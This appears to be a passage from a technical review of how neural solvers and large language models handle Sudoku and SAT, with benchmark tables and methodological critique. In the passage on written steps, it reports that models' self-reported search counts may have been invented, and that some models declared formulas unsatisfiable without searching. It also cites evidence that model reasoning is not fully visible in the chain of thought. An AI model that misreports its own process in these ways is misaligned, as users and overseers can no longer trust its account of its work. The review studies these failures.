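If a model works by propagation, a change to one cell's value should first affect the cells in its row, column and box. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) tested how locally HRM and TRM pass on information. They added noise to one cell's vector and measured what share of the resulting change fell within that cell's neighbourhood.

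| Task in TRM | Neighbourhood | Expected by chance | Draft state, same cycle | Draft state, across cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | adjacent cells on the path | 2.6% | 58.0% | 3.9% |
| Sudoku | 3×3 box | 11.1% | 19.3% | 21.0% |

In mazes, a change to the draft stays close to its source within a cycle and spreads widely after later cycles process it. Miyanishi and Morimura see the same general pattern in all the tasks, with local updates adding up to a global solution. They find that the high-level state's updates are at least as local as the low-level state's, and so argue against the common assumption that the high-level state does global planning.

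Their Sudoku numbers provide only weak support for propagation. A cell shares its box with eight others and has twelve more in its row and column. If a change affected only the cell and these 20 others, all equally, 9/21 of the effect (about 43 percent) would fall in the box. The measured share is less than half of that. The rest may have gone to the row and column, as it would under propagation, or to unrelated cells. Comparing the 20 constrained cells with the remaining 60 would distinguish the two.

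The causal evidence therefore supports the claims that HRM stores a draft, that there are local effects within a cycle, and that TRM reaches a solved state that withstands small disturbances. None of the interventions shows that either network corrects a draft by propagation or local search. Filling in naked singles, the simplest form of propagation, isn't enough to solve these puzzles, which force a conventional solver to backtrack many times. The circuit that Kniazev and Fijalkow found for naked singles could therefore explain only part of how the puzzles are solved.

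### Tiny Recursive Message Passing on random formulas

Salvatori and colleagues' network can also work on SAT. Like NeuroSAT, it represents a formula as a graph, but it has one node per variable instead of one per literal, and two types of edge to mark whether a variable is negated. Each variable has a memory that changes in every round of messages and a draft value that changes more slowly, like TRM's z and y.

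The training data contains no solutions. If the network's current values make the three literals of a clause true with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, treated as independent, the clause contributes

−log(1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃))

to the loss. The loss is small when every clause is likely to be true, so any satisfying assignment is as good as another.

In the simpler of its two revision modes, the network works on a draft of continuous values, and a variable can still change from true to false in a later step. Random noise can move the draft away from a bad region, and the program can run many noisy copies and pick the one the network scores highest.

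In the other mode, a program keeps a list of variables with committed values, which Salvatori and colleagues call a *lattice*. The network proposes values given these commitments. The program tests the resulting assignment, picks a false clause at random and commits one of its free variables to the value that makes the clause true. The program keeps all commitments until a contradiction appears, then discards them all and starts again.

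Salvatori and colleagues describe the Sudoku version of this procedure as a DPLL-style solver with learned propagation and guessing. Unlike DPLL, a search with random restarts can never prove that no solution exists. All the test formulas were satisfiable, so the experiments didn't require such a proof.

The table shows the percentage of formulas for which each method found a satisfying assignment. The "SR" formulas come from NeuroSAT's generator. The networks tested on the largest sizes had trained only on formulas with 40 to 200 variables.

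| Formulas | NeuroSAT | One run | Best of 64 noisy runs | Committed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR, 10 to 40 variables | 79.8 | 79.1 | 89.6 | 99.7 |
| 3-SAT, 10 to 40 variables | 80.6 | 75.6 | 86.7 | 99.5 |
| SR, 40 to 200 variables | 37.3 | 36.6 | 55.8 | 72.5 |
| 3-SAT, 40 to 200 variables | 41.6 | 42.8 | 63.2 | 76.1 |
| SR, 200 to 400 variables | 5.2 | 8.0 | 26.7 | 12.3 |
| 3-SAT, 200 to 300 variables | 11.3 | 17.7 | 44.8 | 29.5 |

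In a single run, the new network does about as well as NeuroSAT up to 200 variables and better above that, with 65,000 parameters instead of 430,000. Most of the improvement comes from repeated attempts and the program that commits values. This program also checks the clauses during the search, which NeuroSAT can't do, so the last column measures the network and the program together.

Commitments help most on small formulas and do worse than noisy runs on the largest. One likely reason is that all the commitments must fit the same solution. As in scattered retrieval, the chance that they all do falls quickly as their number grows. In a noisy run, the model can correct one wrong value in its draft without discarding the rest.

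On a second benchmark, with formulas of up to 256 variables and ratios on both sides of the threshold, the version with commitments solved 95.6 percent of the satisfiable 3-SAT formulas and 72.9 percent of the 4-SAT formulas. All of these formulas are random. As a next step, Salvatori and colleagues propose using the network to guide an exact solver on structured problems, such as scheduling and formulas from program verification.

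### Masking part of an assignment and filling it in again

A *masked diffusion model* is a network that learns to fill in hidden tokens. Zhou and colleagues trained one, an eight-layer Transformer with 6.8 million parameters, on a million random 3-SAT formulas and tested it on formulas with 20 variables and 91 clauses. The values of all 20 variables start hidden. In the usual procedure, the network predicts all the hidden values, keeps one prediction, and repeats until none are hidden. It never changes a value it has kept, so an early mistake is permanent. The model reached 90.6 percent accuracy with this procedure.

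Zhou and colleagues changed only the procedure. Their *random remasking* hides a random subset of the values in the network's complete assignment and has the network fill them in again. It repeats this with the same number of hidden values until the assignment stops changing or it reaches a limit, then hides one fewer. If each round hides half of the values, a wrong value has a 1 in 32 chance of never being hidden in five rounds.

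| Training | Procedure | Accuracy on 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | revealed values are final | 90.6% |
| Standard | random remasking, at most one repeat per level | 86.0% |
| Standard | random remasking, at most 32 repeats per level | 98.5% |
| On the model's own mistakes | revealed values are final | 79.7% |
| On the model's own mistakes | random remasking, at most 32 repeats per level | 99.3% |

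The second row shows that random masks don't help by themselves. The gain comes from repetition, which raised the average number of network calls from 20 to 336. For the last two rows, Zhou and colleagues trained the model on its own partial answers, so it also learned to correct errors in revealed values.

The procedure as a whole is a local search. Zhou and colleagues wrote that part, so we know this without looking inside the network. The search resembles large neighbourhood search, a classical optimization method that keeps part of a solution and solves the rest again. With up to 256 repeats, the procedure solved 97.5 percent of hard Sudokus when it hid values at random, but only 69.6 percent when it hid the values to which the network assigned the lowest confidence. This is probably because the network sometimes assigns high confidence to a wrong value, which the second method would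 rarely revisit.

It is not known how the Transformer fills in the hidden values. Zhou and colleagues point to what amounts to unit propagation and suggest that such local constraints make the task easy to learn. But they did not examine the activations, and a formula with 20 variables is small enough that other methods would also work.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the network trained on its own mistakes leaves correct solutions unchanged. They gave it a correct solution and let it rewrite every value in one pass. It changed nothing on Sudoku, but on 3-SAT it preserved 95.1 percent of the values. Some formulas have several satisfying assignments, so the network may have been moving from one towards another, which can't happen in a Sudoku with a single solution. When they let the network rewrite revealed values while using an older remasking method, accuracy on 3-SAT averaged only 67.7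 percent and varied enormously between runs. Keeping the revealed values fixed within each pass raised it to 96.5 percent.

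## Large language models asked to decide satisfiability

The networks in the earlier sections were trained on formulas, written searches or puzzles of the kind they later had to solve. A general-purpose language model instead receives a formula in its prompt, usually with a request to reason step by step. Its training data probably included descriptions of DPLL, so it may be able to describe a correct procedure without being able to carry it out reliably. The SAT scores in this section come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and current models may score higher.

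### Answering "satisfiable" by default

Zhang and colleagues, who built the matched pairs described in the first section, tested 12 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, o1 and o3-mini, DeepSeek-reasoner, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Each model received the formula as text and had to decide whether it was satisfiable, give a satisfying assignment if there was one, and report the number of guesses and conflicts in its search. The researchers don't mention giving the models access to code or a solver.

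The first tests used random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of five clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. At 3.5, most models were right almost every time. At 5.0 and above, where nearly every formula is unsatisfiable, most models' accuracy fell to near zero because they kept answering "satisfiable". This is cruder than guessing from the ratio, which would have given the right answer at both low and high ratios.

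GPT-5 and o1 did much better at high ratios. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as the ratio rose, although this drop was more gradual than the drop in the actual share of satisfiable formulas and came at higher ratios. Either an imperfect search or a rough guess based on the number of clauses could produce this pattern.

Zhang and colleagues therefore collected unsatisfiable formulas with ratios between 3.5 and 4.0, where a guess from the ratio gives the wrong answer. They used 70 formulas at each of 13 sizes, from 5 to 140 variables, though they did not test every model at every size. The models recognized fewer of these formulas as the number of variables grew, and their performance dropped sharply from 25 variables on. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-reasoner did better than the rest, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku missed nearly all the larger formulas. But every formula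 in this test is unsatisfiable, so a model scores higher if it tends to answer "unsatisfiable", as o1 did in the first experiment.

### Getting both formulas right

Matched pairs remove the reward for leaning either way. With 70 pairs, there are 140 formulas, and simple strategies score as follows:

| Strategy | Formulas right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "satisfiable" | 70 of 140 (50%) | 0 of 70 |
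| Always answer "unsatisfiable" | 70 of 140 (50%) | 0 of 70 |
| Give both formulas the same answer, based on their ratio | 70 of 140 (50%) | 0 of 70 |
| Toss a coin for each formula | about 70 of 140 (50%) | about 17 or 18 of 70 (25%) |

On 3-SAT formulas with 25 or more variables, the models without special training in reasoning typically solved fewer than 20 percent of the pairs, and their accuracy on single formulas was around 50 percent. They did worse on pairs than random guessing would, so they must often have given both formulas in a pair the same answer.

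GPT-5 solved 79 percent of the pairs with 25 variables. Its accuracy on single formulas was therefore between 79 percent, if it got neither formula right in the remaining pairs, and 89.5 percent, if it got one right in each. With 50 variables, only about 20 percent of its runs finished before a timeout, and it solved 35 percent of the pairs in those runs. If the 20 percent refers to pairs, it solved about 5 of 14, too few pairs to distinguish GPT-5 from random guessing. Counting the unfinished pairs as failures would lower the score to about 7 percent.

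The satisfiable formulas in these pairs are also more constrained than ordinary ones. Each is made by changing one clause of an unsatisfiable formula. Any assignment that satisfies the new formula must make the original clause false, since otherwise it would also satisfy the original formula. All solutions therefore agree on the three variables in that clause, and a model that sets any of them wrongly has to backtrack.

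On 2-SAT pairs, GPT-5 still did well with 50 variables. DeepSeek-reasoner faltered at 25, and Claude Opus 4 solved almost no pairs with more than 10. GPT-5's difficulty with 50-variable 3-SAT therefore seems to come from search, which 2-SAT doesn't need, although 3-SAT formulas also tend to have more and longer clauses.

Zhang and colleagues also translated the 3-SAT formulas into *vertex cover* problems, which ask whether a limited number of a graph's nodes can touch every edge. The models gave the same answer to the formula and its translation in 75.3 percent of cases. This agreement is weak evidence of the stable decision rules that Zhang and colleagues take it to indicate, because a model that always answers "yes" would give matching answers every time. The pair scores are more informative. At 25 variables, GPT-5's pair score fell from 79 percent to about 27 percent after translation.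 Part of the drop may come from the size of the graphs. The textbook translation needs two nodes per variable and three per clause, so a formula with 25 variables and 94 clauses becomes a graph with 332 nodes.

### Ten variables around the 3-SAT threshold

An earlier study, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), used much smaller formulas and required a satisfying assignment as well as a verdict. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 on random 3-SAT with at most ten variables. The formulas were presented either as lists of integers or as a menu problem, in which each person likes some dishes and dislikes others. For example, "Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie" means that the order must include nachos or ratatouille, or leave out pie.

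All the models did well far from the threshold and worse near it, where four of the five fell to about 10 percent accuracy on the menu problems. A program that always reported "no solution" would be right about half the time in the middle of this region, so the models must often have proposed assignments that didn't work. R1 did better near the threshold than the others did on easy formulas. It also wrote longer answers for longer formulas, while the other models' answers stayed about the same length.

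Hazra and colleagues also counted the satisfying assignments of each formula. A model that tries assignments more or less at random should do better on formulas with many satisfying assignments. The other four models did better on these formulas, but R1's accuracy hardly changed with the number of satisfying assignments. This is good evidence that R1 was doing something more systematic, although formulas of this size have at most 1,024 possible assignments.

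Other tests from 2025 had similar results. For *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned formulas into 2,100 short stories with conditions. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on 65.0 percent of the hard unsatisfiable ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. In *SATQuest* (2025), which also includes harder tasks such as satisfying as many clauses as possible, o3-mini had the highest accuracy at 0.56, followed by R1 at 0.42. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 Pro had a perfect score up to the sixth difficulty level, while most other models failed from the third level on.

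### Right verdicts with wrong assignments

A correct answer of "satisfiable" is weak evidence that a model solved the formula if it can't produce a satisfying assignment. Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, scored answers and assignments separately. They used 2-SAT so that computational hardness could not explain failures, and generated families of formulas with a known structure. In one family, each formula contains a contradictory cycle of implications, which makes it unsatisfiable. In another, the formulas are satisfiable and contain groups of variables that depend on one another. The models answered in text, and a program checked their assignments.

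The table gives percentages for formulas with 50 clauses.

| Model | Right verdict, unsatisfiable formulas | Right verdict, satisfiable formulas | Valid assignment, satisfiable formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 11.7 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 40.0 | 83.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 81.7 | 98.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 56.7 | 100.0 | 8.3 |

Llama-3.3 mostly answered "satisfiable" regardless of the formula. GPT-OSS correctly classified every satisfiable formula but gave a valid assignment for only 8.3 percent of them. On formulas with 10 clauses, its assignments were valid 83.3 percent of the time, so it could produce valid assignments but did so less often as the formulas grew.

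A single false clause makes an assignment invalid, so an invalid assignment can still be nearly right. If a model's assignment made each clause true with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all 50 clauses would be true about 8 percent of the time. A random assignment makes a clause with two literals true with probability 0.75 and would almost never satisfy all 50. GPT-OSS may therefore have made a few mistakes in an otherwise sensible assignment. Reporting the number of false clauses would help distinguish this from guessing.

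### Surface guesses, slips and token limits

A wrong answer can come from a guess based on surface features, from a slip in a sound procedure, or from running out of tokens before the procedure ends. These causes predict different things:

| Cause | Matched pairs | Written steps | Effect of a larger token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface guess | usually the same answer to both | missing or irrelevant to the verdict | little |
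| Slip in a sound procedure | errors on either formula or both | mostly valid, with an identifiable first error | little, unless the model checks its work |
| Token limit | no answer, or a guess at the end | valid but unfinished | large |

The evidence points clearly to surface guessing in the models that answer "satisfiable" at every ratio. Hazra and colleagues also describe models other than R1 that outlined a method, wrote that the formula was too complex to solve by hand, and then declared it unsatisfiable.

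Slips are easier to see in R1 because its full written reasoning is available. In one trace for a satisfiable formula with ten variables, R1 guessed values, applied unit propagation and backtracked after conflicts. But it kept using a value for x₃ that an earlier backtrack had removed, and it twice deduced a literal from a clause that was already true. It then declared the formula unsatisfiable without exploring the whole search tree. On another problem, it considered only 47 of the 48 clauses. Hazra and colleagues analysed these traces qualitatively, so we don't know what share of failures such slips cause.

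The token limit was probably not the main obstacle for formulas this small. R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, and a search over ten variables needs at most 20,480 tokens in the compact format of Pan and colleagues. R1 uses many more words per step, so some of its runs could still have hit the limit, but in the trace above it stopped on its own.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give broader evidence for slips. They had 24 models write and check logical proofs in a simple formal language, and a program located the first real error in each proof. The problems and proofs take up at most a few pages, which makes token limits an unlikely cause of failure. Models often wrote a proof with an invalid step but rejected the same step when they saw it in isolation. They could therefore recognize the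 rule and still fail to apply it consistently in a longer argument. (Arkoudas and Batzoglou left out plain satisfiability because a model could hand it to a solver.)

GPT-5's results on 50-variable 3-SAT show the third cause, or something similar, since about 80 percent of its runs timed out. We don't know whether those runs were partway through a valid search or had already gone wrong. A longer time limit would help settle this, and so would reporting timeouts separately from wrong answers.

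Matched pairs can also help distinguish surface guesses from slips, because a model that gives both formulas the same answer always gets exactly one right. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on pairs of small graph-colouring problems. It answered 77 percent of single problems correctly and got both answers right in 60 percent of pairs. If its errors on the two members were independent, the pair score would be 0.77², or 59 percent, close to the measured value. The measured scores imply that GPT-5 got both members wrong in about 6 percent of pairs, so some of its errors must have come from something other than a shared surface feature. These errors could be slips, but random guesses would also produce pairs with two wrong answers.

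### What the written steps show

Anyone can check a written search line by line. If every step is valid and the search covers every case, the verdict is correct however the model arrived at it. An invalid step makes the argument fail, even when the verdict is right.

A model's own summary of its search is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues compared the number of guesses each model reported with the number MiniSat made. MiniSat's count peaks near the 3-SAT threshold, but the models' counts stayed low or fluctuated without a peak there. The models may not have searched the way MiniSat does, or they may have searched but reported invented numbers. Zhang and colleagues did not use these counts in the rest of the study.

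R1's traces are better evidence because they contain the search. Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 "seems to have learned the underlying logic of search". Its behaviour supports this for formulas given as lists of integers. Its search was noticeably less structured on the menu problems, which have the same logic, so the procedure depends on a familiar format. Nobody has traced how R1 computes an individual deduction, and the same is true of the models that Pan and colleagues trained.

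Language models can also do useful computation that does not appear in the text they write. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 61.7 to 91.7 percent on one task when the text before its answer included a count from 1 to 100, although selection effects may have influenced this figure. The task was not SAT, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's written steps as a complete record of its reasoning.

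### Access to code and solvers

Many of these failures disappear if the model only has to write down the formula. Hazra and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, to translate the menu problems into logical formulas, which they gave to MiniSat. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent at every ratio. Translation is much easier than solving because the model can translate one person's preferences at a time. The menu problems also followed fixed templates that a short conventional program could have translated, so the result doesn't show how well the approach would work on problems in ordinary language.

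*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without tools on 44 kinds of problem. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81 percent for GPT-5 and by 43.95 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. These figures cover problems from arithmetic to Sudoku, so they don't give the effect on SAT alone. The SAT problems have only 3 to 8 variables, and the generator skips any without a solution, so a model never has to establish that a formula is unsatisfiable.

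The answers "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" need different kinds of evidence. For a formula with 75 variables and 320 clauses, a program can quickly check a satisfying assignment by finding one true literal in each clause. An unsatisfiable formula has no such short evidence in general, since failing to find an assignment doesn't prove that none exists.

One way to prove unsatisfiability is *resolution*, which combines two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation. In the four-clause formula from the first section, (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) together give x₂, and (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂) give not x₂. Combining these two results gives a contradiction. A checker can verify the proof one step at a time, so the checking time is roughly proportional to the proof's length.

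But the proof can be very long. The *pigeonhole formulas* encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. They are obviously unsatisfiable, yet Armin Haken proved in 1985 that their resolution proofs grow exponentially with n. A complete DPLL search on an unsatisfiable formula corresponds to a resolution proof, so a language model that wrote out such a search for these formulas would also need exponentially many tokens. Stronger proof systems have short proofs for the pigeonhole formulas, but no proof system that a computer can check quickly has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

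### The case for certified answers

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that neural networks should work together with symbolic programs when the constraints are strict and can be written down, checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. In their view, the network should propose answers, suggest where to search, or turn images and text into symbols, and a solver or checker should guarantee the result.

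Their central point is that accuracy describes a set of answers, while a user needs to know whether a particular answer is correct. If a model is right 99.9 percent of the time, the user still can't tell which answers are wrong. More samples or longer reasoning can reduce the number of errors but can't identify the ones that remain, and a model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

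Most of Kong and colleagues' evidence comes from Sudoku. SATNet, a neural solver, filled in 98.3 percent of puzzles correctly when they had 31 to 42 clues, as in training, but only 3.2 percent when they had 17 to 34. AKOrN, a later network, reached 89.5 percent on the puzzles with fewer clues, using 4,096 samples per puzzle. NeurASP satisfied every constraint after training on 25 examples, but its network only reads the digits from images, and a symbolic solver does the rest. Kong and colleagues accept that the systems learn different things and regard this as the advantage of their approach. The comparison is a good argument for using a solver when the rules are known, but it doesn't show what a network can learn.

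Their argument also depends on answers being easy to check. Sudoku grids and satisfying assignments are, but to check a claim of unsatisfiability, the checker needs a proof. A conventional solver can often find one, but a language model could also write one, in which case the answer would require a symbolic checker but no symbolic solver.

A trained network's answers don't have to be certified one by one. Mohsenvand's proofs for layers trained on family relations cover inputs of every size, so those layers need no checker when they run. A symbolic program still had to examine the weights, but only once. A trained network can therefore come with a guarantee, although so far only for tasks far simpler than SAT. Kong and colleagues argue that architecture alone can't close the gap without resolving whether P equals NP. Their argument applies to problems of unlimited size, not to a 9×9 Sudoku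 or to formulas with at most 20 variables.

The test that Kong and colleagues propose for their position doesn't match it either. They would consider the position refuted if a purely neural system violated the constraints in fewer than 1 percent of cases on a benchmark that was fixed in advance and differs from its training data. But their main objection was that such a system doesn't indicate which of its answers are wrong, and a system could pass the test without doing so. Passing would show that learned reasoning had become reliable under that change in the data, though a user who needed certainty about a single answer would still have to check it.

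A symbolic solver's guarantee covers only the formula it receives, which may not match the original problem. If a language model leaves out one person's preferences when it translates a menu problem into a formula, MiniSat's answer will be correct for that formula but may be wrong for the menu problem.
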